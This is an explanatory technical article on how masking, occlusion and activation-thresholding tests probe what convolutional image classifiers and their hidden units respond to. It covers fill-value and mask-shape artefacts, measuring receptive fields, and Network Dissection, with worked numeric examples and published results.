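# Masking tests of what a vision network responds to: masking the image, masking the activations, and what distorts the result

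## What a masking test measures, and how the mask can interfere

In a masking test, an experimenter hides part of an image, or part of what a neural network has computed from it, and compares the network's responses with and without the mask. If the response to a photograph of a dog drops when the dog's head is hidden, the head presumably mattered. Researchers have used such tests for more than a decade to explain single decisions of image classifiers (networks that sort images into a fixed list of categories) and to find out what the parts inside a network respond to.

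A masking test removes part of an image to see how the network's output changes. But something has to fill the gap, and the network responds to the fill too.

### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

Most of the experiments use convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over the output of the layer below. At every position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A ReLU usually follows, which sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

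Applying one filter at every position produces one channel of the layer. That channel is a unit, which many papers call a "neuron" or "filter". The grid of values it produces is its activation map. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write this map as a function a(x, p), which gives one number for image x at each position p. Since a unit produces many numbers, the experimenter has to decide whether its response is the value at one position, the largest value anywhere, or the average. This choice can change the result and is easy to overlook.

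Many published tests measure a class score, the network's final output for one category, rather than the activation of a hidden unit. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) define their method for either, but by default they measure the score that VGG16, a widely used classifier, assigns to the correct class. A class score combines evidence from many units, so a region can strongly affect one unit but barely affect the score, or the reverse.

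A single value in an activation map depends on a limited patch of the image, the unit's receptive field at that position. Pixels outside the patch cannot affect the value, so an experimenter can check the test by masking only those pixels and confirming that the value stays the same. The patch grows with depth. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions in a row, which have a receptive field of 7×7 pixels.

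These 49 pixels do not affect the output equally. If every weight is one and there is no ReLU, the number of paths from each pixel to the output, counted along one dimension of the field, is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths to the output and a corner pixel has one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that with many layers this profile approaches a Gaussian. It calls the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For n layers of uniform filters k pixels wide, the standard deviation of the Gaussian is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With twenty layers of 3×3 filters, it is about 3.7 pixels, while the full field is 41 pixels across.

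The proof needs simplifying assumptions, but Luo and colleagues also measured near-Gaussian shapes in networks with random weights and ReLUs, and found that the effective receptive field can grow during training. In a masking test, a patch over the middle of the receptive field can therefore eliminate a unit's response while a patch of the same size near the edge has almost no effect, regardless of what the image shows there.

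### Deletion, preservation and LIME

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) defined two complementary tests, which they call games. In a deletion test, the experimenter hides a region and measures how far the response falls. In a preservation test, the experimenter hides everything except a region and measures how much of the response survives. The aim is to find the smallest region that substantially lowers the response when hidden, or maintains it when everything else is hidden.

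Fong and Vedaldi describe the hiding with a mask m that gives each pixel u a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). The altered pixel is then

x′(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · b(u)

where b is the fill value, in their case an average colour or random noise. As a third option they blur the hidden pixels. Blurring is gentler but leaves some of the content in place, so a network that copes well with blur may show no drop even though it depends heavily on the region.

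Deletion tests roughly whether a region is necessary, and preservation tests whether it is sufficient. The two can disagree when an image contains the same evidence twice. If a photograph shows two dogs, hiding either one may barely change the "dog" score, which could be misread as showing that neither dog matters. Yet the score stays high when either dog is kept alone. Even with a single object, the two tests select regions of different sizes. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally selects fewer pixels, because disrupting the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than preserving it.

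Fong and colleagues ran both tests on a photograph of a porcupine and varied the area of the mask. Blurring the most important 20% or so of the image lowered the class score to about that of a completely blurred picture. Keeping only about 15% and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the untouched photograph. The rest of the scene may have lowered the original score, or the blur around the kept region may have raised the new one, and the test alone cannot show which.

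Some methods try many random masks instead of searching for the best one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known of these, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the classifier's probability for one class each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which segments were visible. The fit counts versions close to the original image more heavily and limits how many segments the model can use. LIME takes each segment's fitted weight as its importance, which is positive if the segment supports the class and negative if it counts against it.

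### Three operations that share a name

The tests described so far use input masking, in which the experimenter replaces pixels before the network runs. This works on any model, including one whose internals the experimenter can't access.

In activation masking, the experimenter still chooses a region of the image, but removes the corresponding positions from the activation maps inside the network. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) describes a procedure that switches these activations off while the network runs, so that the effects of the hidden region do not spread to the next layer. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, carry a mask from layer to layer for the same purpose. Near the border of the region, an activation depends on both hidden and visible pixels, so each method needs a rule for handling these mixed cases.

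Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, let the experimenter remove part of an image more directly. They process an image as a set of patches, so the experimenter can leave some out. A convolutional network needs an unbroken grid of pixels and, as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out, cannot naturally ignore a gap in it.

Unit ablation, or silencing, hides no part of the image. Bau and colleagues force a chosen unit to output zero at every position and leave the rest of the network as it was, without retraining. In a VGG16 network that classifies scenes, they silenced four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. So the later layers made heavy use of those four units when they recognised ski resorts. What the units respond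 to is a separate matter, and Bau and colleagues had to establish it by comparing the activation maps with labelled image regions. (The answer was snow, mountains, houses and trees.)

Activation masking and unit ablation are easy to confuse because both can write zeros into activation maps. Activation masking clears some positions in all the units of a layer, whereas ablation clears all positions in one unit. Input masking and activation masking can show which region of a picture drives a response, while ablation can show what a unit contributes to the computation downstream. One kind of evidence can't replace the other, because a unit may respond strongly and exclusively to dog heads even though the classifier doesn't use it.

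### What the mask adds

Networks tend to work well on images like those they trained on. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists this similarity as one of the conditions for good performance, along with enough data and a suitable design. An input that breaks the condition is out-of-distribution. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) explains the term as "statistically different from natural examples in the dataset" and counts masked, occluded and blurred images among such inputs. Few photographs contain a perfectly black square, so a network's response to an image with one may have little to do with how it handles ordinary pictures.

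Fong and Vedaldi found an extreme version of this when they let an optimiser choose the deletion mask freely, with the class scores as its target. For one picture, with a constant colour as the fill, the mask left a pole intact and drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. For another, with several kinds of fill combined, it added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. The network no longer recognised the pictures correctly, though the objects were still there. Fong and Vedaldi responded by forcing masks to be smooth and shifting them slightly at random. Ordinary tests are probably less badly affected, because a hand-placed square isn't optimised to exploit the network's weak spots. But the weak spots exist in both cases, and when they push predictions in a consistent direction, researchers call the effect missingness bias, a term from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues,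 2022).

Balasubramanian and Feizi divide the effect of a mask into three parts: the loss of content, the new colour that replaces it, and the shape of the mask. A masking test is meant to measure only the effect of losing the content.

The colour of the mask can affect the result. Black is popular because its pixel value is zero, which looks like no input. Jain and colleagues object that this intuition fails when only part of the image is masked, or when the network adds its own constants to what it computes. Many networks also first subtract the average colour of their training images, so the colour that reaches the first layer as zero is usually a mid-grey. But houses can be grey, just as cars can be black, and Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that any fixed colour can carry information. They also describe the reverse error, in which a segment already has the fill colour, so hiding it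 changes nothing and it scores zero however much the network depends on it.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, found evidence that a mask's colour alone can change the result. They laid stripes over 80 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The stripes were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks did worst with black, while most of the transformers did worst with the scene's colours. Human participants in a matching task also did worst with the scene's colours, but only by a small margin (85.5% correct, against 87.4% with black). The stripes always covered the same places, so the hidden content cannot explain these differences.

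This experiment measured classification accuracy, so its result may not hold for every hidden unit. It also doesn't prove that colours taken from the picture are a neutral fill. King and colleagues suggest that these colours, especially those of the scene, may help the convolutional networks recognise the object. If so, the fill puts information back into the image.

The outline of a mask can also reveal what was removed. If someone cuts a pair of sunglasses out of a portrait along the frame, the hole is still shaped like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi measure this mask-shape leakage by comparing such a mask with the same mask cut into four and rearranged. Leakage tends to keep the correct class score high, while an unfamiliar fill tends to lower it, so the two errors can cancel. If the score doesn't change after masking, the content may have been irrelevant, or the network may have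 got the same information from the shape of the hole.

In practice, a mask's colour and outline are hard to separate, because the network can detect the outline only where the fill differs from its surroundings.

### One row of pixels

In a simple example, a row of eight pixels all have the value 5, and a unit has the filter (−1, 0, 1). At each position the filter subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, so it detects edges where the row gets brighter from left to right. On this uniform row it gives 0 at every interior position. The mask then sets positions 4 and 5 to 0.

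| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Masked row | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | – | 0 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| After ReLU | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |

Masking has produced a strong response in a row that contained nothing for this unit to detect. Part of the response is at position 6, which the mask did not cover, because the filter there subtracts position 5 from position 7 and gets 5 − 0. Balasubramanian and Feizi found a similar effect in ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier: one activation map had a bright band along the top edge of a zero-filled square. They suspect that there, too, the abrupt change to zero activates edge-sensitive filters.

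Filling the gap with 5 instead of 0 makes the response disappear. With a fill of 8, positions 3 and 4 respond at strength 3, and positions 5 and 6 do not respond. All three versions hide the same pixels with the same outline and differ only in the fill value.

The problem is worse when the row contains something. If positions 4 and 5 start at 9, forming a bright bar on a background of 5, the unit responds with 4 at positions 3 and 4, the left edge of the bar. Replacing the bar with zeros moves the response to positions 5 and 6 and raises it to 5. An experimenter who records the largest value in the map will find that removing the only thing the unit responded to made the response stronger. A fill of 5 gives the right answer, zero, but only because the background is 5 on both sides. In a real photograph, the colours along the border of a mask vary, so no single fill value can match them all.

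## Sliding a small patch over the image to find what a unit sees

The simplest masking test, called occlusion sensitivity, covers one small part of the image at a time. The experimenter places a patch in one corner, runs the network, records the response, then moves the patch a few pixels and repeats until it has covered every part of the image. Plotting the change in response at each patch position gives a map of which parts of the image affect the response most. Two papers, from 2013 and 2014, introduced the versions that later work on convolutional networks builds on, one mainly to study a classifier's decisions and the other to measure receptive fields.

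### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classifier really locates the object in a photograph or just goes by the surroundings. Their network had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and they had trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The test ran as follows:

1. Run the intact image and find the activation map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, that responds most strongly.
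2. Cover part of the image with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record the activation of that map summed over all positions, the probability of the correct class, and the most probable label.
4. Move the square and repeat.

Zeiler and Fergus do not report the size of the square or the step between positions, so their maps are hard to reproduce from the text alone.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" gives three examples. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability fell most when the patch covered a wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest map responded to people's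 faces, while the class probability depended on a dog.

In two of the three pictures, the hidden unit and the class score were most sensitive to different parts of the image. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference in the third picture to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. Three pictures can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an occlusion map of a class score is no substitute for one of a hidden unit.

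In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether hiding the same part of the face changed a layer's activations in the same direction across dogs. They used five frontal photographs, masked the same part in each, and subtracted the layer's activations with the mask from those without it. They scored how often the signs of these differences disagreed between dogs. In layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts, so hiding an eye changed the layer in a fairly consistent way. Some of this consistency may come from the mask. If the eyes sit at similar places in frontal portraits, the same patch adds the same edges at the same positions. In layer 7 the gap between these parts and random ones nearly vanished (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073).

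### Discrepancy maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used the patch to measure the receptive fields of individual units. They studied two networks with the same architecture. ImageNet-CNN had learned to classify objects, and Places-CNN had learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million images. For each unit they did the following:

1. Run 200,000 images, about half scenes and half objects, and keep the K images that activate the unit most. (They do not state K.)
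2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image. Each copy has an 11×11 patch of random pixel values at a different place, on a grid with a stride of 3 pixels.
3. Run every copy and record how much the unit's activation differs from its activation on the original. These differences form the discrepancy map of that image.
4. Shift each map so that its centre lies where the unit responded most strongly.
5. Average the shifted maps over the K images.

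An image 227 pixels wide, a common input size for this architecture, has room for 73 patch positions in each direction, so there are 5,329 copies in all.

The last two steps turn a test of one picture into a measurement of the unit. A single discrepancy map depends on what the photograph happens to contain, and if the relevant object fills only one corner of the receptive field, only that corner shows up. Averaging over aligned maps keeps what the pictures have in common, which is how far from the unit's own position the content still matters. It also discards what the content was. To find that out, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the image regions that activated each unit and asked them to name the common theme. (Network Dissection later replaced the workers with a collection of labelled images.)

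*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) gives pseudocode for a version of the procedure. For each patch position, this version sums the absolute differences over a unit's whole activation map and adds the total to every pixel under the patch. It skips positions near the image border to save computation.

Zhou and colleagues compared the measured fields with the theoretical ones. The sizes below are the side lengths of a square, in pixels, and the ± values presumably give the spread across units. The last column is the Places-CNN size divided by the theoretical size.

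| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN, measured | ImageNet-CNN, measured | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical receptive field grows tenfold, but the measured field grows only fourfold. A typical pool5 unit in Places-CNN responds appreciably to about 14% of the pixels that could affect it. The measured sizes are almost the same in the two networks although they learned different tasks, which suggests that the architecture affects field size more than the training images do.

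### Why the measured field is smaller

The path-counting argument of Luo and colleagues predicts that this kind of gap exists and widens with depth. The width of the Gaussian grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Going from 20 to 80 layers of uniform 3×3 filters doubles the standard deviation of the Gaussian but makes the theoretical field almost four times as wide.

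The gap also exists in trained networks. Luo and colleagues examined a network for labelling street scenes whose top units had a theoretical field of 505 pixels. Training widened the effective field in that network from about 100 pixels across to almost 150.

These two lines of evidence agree in direction but measure different things. Luo and colleagues used gradients, which describe how the response changes with a tiny change in each pixel, whereas a patch makes a large change to many pixels at once. Their theory also concerns deep stacks of similar layers, while the networks of Zhou and colleagues had only five convolutional layers, with pooling in between. The theory explains why the field should be smaller than the theoretical maximum, but it can't predict the 72 pixels.

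The measured sizes also depend on the experimenter's cut-off. Luo and colleagues count a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence exceeds 4.55% of the influence at the centre. Zhou and colleagues do not state their cut-off. For a Gaussian profile, a cut-off at half the peak gives a width of about 2.4 standard deviations, and one at 5% of the peak gives about 4.9, so this choice alone can double the measured size.

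The patch also blurs the map. An 11-pixel patch can overlap a 19-pixel field at 29 positions along a row, so if the experimenter records each change at the patch's centre, the field can look up to 29 pixels wide before any cut-off. The close match at pool1 (17.8 against 19) may therefore be partly due to a cut-off that happened to trim the blur.

### Two cues that each score zero

Like any other deletion test, a sliding patch can miss evidence that appears more than once, even within a single object. Suppose a unit takes the larger of two values from the layer below, as max pooling does, and each of a dog's eyes in a photograph produces a value of 6. A patch that hides only one eye sets that eye's value to 0, but the unit still outputs 6.

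| Hidden | Left eye | Right eye | Unit's response | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Left eye | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Right eye | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both eyes score zero in the map, although the unit responds only to them. If the left eye produced 6 and the right eye 5, the left would score 1 and the right 0, which would still understate the effect of both.

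The way the experimenter summarises the activation map can create the same problem. When a picture shows two dogs that produce equally strong responses, hiding one doesn't change the result if the experimenter records only the map's largest value. If the experimenter records the sum over the map, as in the test of Zeiler and Fergus, hiding one dog halves it. But a sum combines values from all positions, so it can't be used directly to measure a receptive field.

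Testing pairs of patches would reveal both eyes, but 5,000 positions give about 12.5 million pairs for each image. Hiding random subsets, as LIME does, takes less computation. If each eye is visible in half of the trials, independently of the other, the average response is 6 when the left eye is visible and 3 when it isn't. An unweighted linear fit then reveals both eyes, giving each a weight of 3.

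Another option is to remove content step by step without putting it back. Zhou and colleagues did this in a separate experiment that measured the class score rather than a unit's response. They divided a correctly classified scene into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the scene. When the segments were objects outlined by people, the simplified bedrooms still contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. In the example with the eyes, this procedure would remove one eye with no effect, and the other would then become essential. The result would show that an eye matters, but not that either eye is enough.

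Gradients have a related problem, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out. When a response has levelled off, the gradient can be zero even though the inputs matter. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, instead compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. The paper leaves open how to choose a good reference, a problem much like choosing a fill value for a patch.

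### Content that holds a unit back

A patch can also raise a unit's response by hiding something that inhibits it. Suppose a unit receives 6 from a dog's face and −4 from a fence beside it, so its response is 2. Hiding the face leaves −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, a drop of 2. Hiding the fence raises the response from 2 to 6. A map of absolute changes shows 4 for the fence and 2 for the face, so an experimenter could mistake the unit for a fence detector. A map of signed drops shows +2 for the face and −4 for the fence.

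MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* function subtracts the masked response from the original one and keeps the sign, so positive values mark regions that support the response. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* uses absolute values instead.

Knowing whether the unit's response rose or fell isn't enough to identify the cause. The response may rise because the patch hid something inhibitory, or because the patch's own edges or texture excited the unit. It may fall because the patch hid the preferred feature, or because it added texture where the unit responds best to a blank area. Repeating the test with a different fill helps separate these cases, because the hidden content stays the same while the added texture changes.

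The choice of images also affects the result. Zhou and colleagues used only the images that activated a unit most. These probably contain little that inhibits the unit, so averages over them mostly show where the excitatory content is.

### How patch size and fill change the map

A small patch locates content precisely but may hide too little to change the response. Enlarging it hides more but makes the location less precise. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the patch size for a photograph that a classifier labelled "match stick" and measured the class probability. The region of positive evidence around the flame grew with the patch. They found similar instability in other explanation methods, and average accuracy scores over many images did not reveal it.

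Large patches can also make the map highlight the wrong place. Suppose the two eyes are each 5 pixels wide and their centres are 20 pixels apart. An 11-pixel patch cannot cover both, so the map stays at zero everywhere. A 45-pixel patch covers both whenever its centre is within 10 pixels of their midpoint. If the experimenter records each change at the patch's centre, the map shows one blob centred on the bridge of the nose, which the unit ignores.

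A 45-pixel mask is realistic, because the MathWorks function by default uses a mask 20% as wide as the input and moves it in steps of 10%, which for a 224-pixel image means 45 and 22 pixels. That mask has almost 17 times the area of the patch that Zhou and colleagues used. In one of the function's settings, content near the border may also look less important than it is, because the first mask is centred on the corner of the image and only about a quarter of it covers the image.

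*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) reports that replacing a single pixel measurably changed a classifier's prediction, which surprised the researchers. But the signs of these effects, positive or negative, were hard to interpret, and the researchers settled on windows 10 pixels wide for ImageNet pictures.

Zhou and colleagues filled the patch with random pixels, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) presents as an extension of the grey square. Random pixels avoid a single fixed colour but add a lot of fine texture. The MathWorks default is the average colour of the input, which adds little texture but still leaves an outline.

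A third approach fills the patch with likely content. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of the 2017 paper, samples replacements for each patch from a probability model based on the surrounding pixels. It averages the classifier's probability over the samples and compares the log odds of that average with the log odds of the original prediction. Each pixel's score is the average of these differences over all patches that contain it. In the 2017 version, the resulting maps focused more closely on the object than maps made with replacements that ignored the surroundings.

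However, a patch now scores highly only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch in the middle of a blue sky would score about zero even if the response depended entirely on blue, because the infilling model would replace it with more blue. The sharper map may be right for finding distinctive content, but it doesn't show everything that drives the response.

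### Later tests on hidden units

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used the patch test to check whether people understand a unit after seeing images that activate it. They studied units in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and averaged each unit's activation over positions. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and found the two places where a 90×90 patch left the activation lowest and highest. The patch had the average colour of the pixels it hid. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that activated the unit more.

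Crowd workers were right 60% of the time without any help, compared with 50% for guessing. Example images raised this to 66% to 67%, whether they were photographs or synthetic images optimised to excite the unit. Looking at images that strongly excite a unit is therefore a poor substitute for running the occlusion test. The patch may explain part of the difficulty, since participants had to predict the effect of its fill and edges as well as the loss of content.

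In the University of Washington master's thesis *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) compared several ways to locate the receptive fields of hidden units in the classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. Fu followed Zhou and colleagues but scaled the patch to the unit, making it 10% as wide as the theoretical field and moving it by half its width at each step. For a 195-pixel field, this gives a patch of 19 pixels and a stride of 9. Fu filled each patch with fresh random noise and averaged the absolute changes in the unit's response over 100 images.

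Fu compared these maps with guided backpropagation, which traces a response back to the pixels through gradients and keeps only positive contributions. The occlusion maps agreed almost perfectly with the sum of the guided-backpropagation maps for excitation and suppression. Two such different methods are unlikely to share all their errors, so the agreement supports both. But Fu measured agreement with a Pearson correlation, and shows elsewhere in the thesis that large areas near zero inflate it. The agreement is also weak evidence about cases where noise is a poor fill. Fu warns that a unit driven by fine texture may barely react when noise replaces that texture, because noise is fine texture too.

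The thesis mainly studied a method from neurophysiology, where researchers locate a neuron's receptive field by showing an animal simple bars. This is nearly the reverse of occlusion, because it adds a bar to an empty background. Fu presented 33,984 black and white bars to each unit and combined the ones that produced strong responses into a map. In the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, the horizontal centres of the excitatory regions in these maps correlated at 0.81 with those from guided backpropagation. The correlation fell quickly in deeper layers.

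The bars failed largely because they hardly excited the deeper units. In AlexNet, even the best black and white bar usually produced less than half of a unit's average response to its ten best natural image patches. One unit in the third layer responded to a magenta spot near the centre of its field, but the map made with black and white bars showed the field off to one side. Coloured bars corrected that unit's map, but the general decline with depth remained. An occlusion test avoids this problem by starting from a natural image that already drives the unit, but its map depends on which images the experimenter picked.

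## Thresholding activation maps: Network Dissection and its successors

An occlusion map shows where in an image a unit is sensitive, but a person still has to name what is there. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. The method leaves the images untouched, so no fill value can distort the result. It marks the places where a unit is strongly active and finds the labelled concept that best matches them.

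### From activation map to label

The method needs images with detailed labels. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most labels outline particular pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to the full image. A pixel can carry several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

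1. Run all the images and collect the unit's activation at every position of every map.
2. Find the cut-off that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the points between the original positions with weighted averages of the nearest values.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the cut-off. They form the threshold mask M.
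5. Compare the mask with the labelled area L of every concept, using the intersection over union (IoU).
6. Give the unit the label with the highest score.

The IoU is the number of pixels that the mask and the concept share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Both sums cover the whole dataset except images that have no labels in the concept's category. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They summarise a layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector.

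Each unit has its own cut-off, set so that every unit is "on" at the same share of positions. Even a unit with no distinctive strong response therefore gets a mask and a best-matching concept, and only the IoU threshold can exclude it.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

With 10,000 images and 7×7 activation maps, a unit produces 490,000 values, of which 2,450 pass the cut-off. At least 7,550 images therefore contain no passing value, so the label depends on a minority of the images.

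In a 224-pixel image, each position of a 7×7 map covers 32×32 pixels. A threshold mask gets its smooth outline from the interpolation, and the mask's size depends partly on how strongly the unit responds. Suppose one position in a row has the value 10, its neighbours have 0, and the cut-off is 8. The enlarged map falls from 10 to 0 over 32 pixels and drops below 8 after about 6, so the mask is 13 pixels wide. If the peak is 40, the mask is 51 pixels wide, even if the object is the same size.

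An IoU can also overstate or understate how well a unit matches a concept. If a unit's active area is 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000, and they share 500, the IoU is 500 / 3,500 = 0.143. That is more than three times the threshold, although half of the active area lies outside the concept. With the same two areas, 154 shared pixels would be enough to pass, even with 85% of the active area outside the concept. A unit that is active on only 300 pixels, all of them inside the concept, scores 0.1. A unit that responds only to dogs' noses may therefore score worse on "dog" than a less selective unit with a larger active area.

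The 0.5% cut-off also limits how high a common concept can score. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. If one colour covers 12.5% of all pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04, even if the whole mask lies on that colour. A perfect detector of that colour would fail the test. (Interpolation changes the 0.5% somewhat, so the limit is approximate.)

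### Results by layer and network

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used descriptions that people had written for units in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They kept the units whose descriptions other raters accepted. For each unit, raters then saw 15 images with its most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In a longer account of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also sort the units by the type of concept in the human description.

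| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour or texture | Material | Object, part or scene | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 2 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 2 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 9 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 8 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

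Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last. The automatic labels are least reliable in the early layers, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having too few low-level concepts. Even in conv5, raters rejected 29% of the automatic labels, not counting the 62 units that people couldn't interpret either. Some errors are near misses. The algorithm labelled one conv4 unit "chequered" while people labelled it "windows", and a mask over rows of window panes fits both.

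Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks and found the largest number of distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They caution that this count may favour large networks, and when they divided it by the number of units, VGG came first. Networks trained to classify scenes had more detectors than those trained to classify ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

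The networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if the detector labels reflect what a network has learned to use.

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any activation pattern might match one by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this by using a rotation to replace the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 with random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because later layers could undo it exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers on the rotated units and got an accuracy of 51.7%, against 51.9% for the original ones. The rotated layer was about as useful for classification but much harder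 to label, so the original units match human concepts better than random mixtures do. But the mixtures still matched a fifth as many concepts, so a score above 0.04 is weak evidence about any single unit.

### Where a unit is active and what made it active

A threshold mask marks the positions where a unit's output was high, which are not the same as the pixels the unit responded to. Each output depends on a receptive field wider than the cell that represents it in the mask. In the 2014 patch experiments, units in the last pooling layer of a scene network had effective receptive fields averaging 72 pixels wide. A field that wide covers about five times as many pixels as a 32-pixel-wide cell.

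The cause of a unit's response can lie entirely outside the mask. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, and a unit has the filter (0, 0, 1), which copies the value of its right-hand neighbour. The activation map is 9 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else, so the threshold mask covers only position 3. Changing the pixel there has no effect on the response, but setting position 4 to zero eliminates it. Zhou and colleagues list this as a possible bias of their method, since a unit may be off-centre in its receptive field, which would shift the mask by a few pixels. The shift could be larger in a deep layer, where one step on the map can equal 32 pixels of the image.

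A wide receptive field also lets the context affect a unit's activation. A unit whose mask covers aeroplanes may depend on the sky around them, but the mask looks the same either way. The mask also doesn't show which property of the marked object matters. Zhou and colleagues followed the 256 conv5 units of an object classifier while they retrained it on scenes, and 117 of the units changed their label. In 96 of these, the old and new concepts were similar mainly in shape, texture or colour, and in only 13 were they similar types of object. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. It may have been responding to something white and textured all along, and a mask over a white dog can't rule that out.

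A unit can also be highly active at a position without the rest of the network using that activity. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its variants explain a classifier's prediction with a weighted sum of activation maps, one weight per unit. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov et al., 2024) reports that these maps can highlight areas of an image that the model cannot use.

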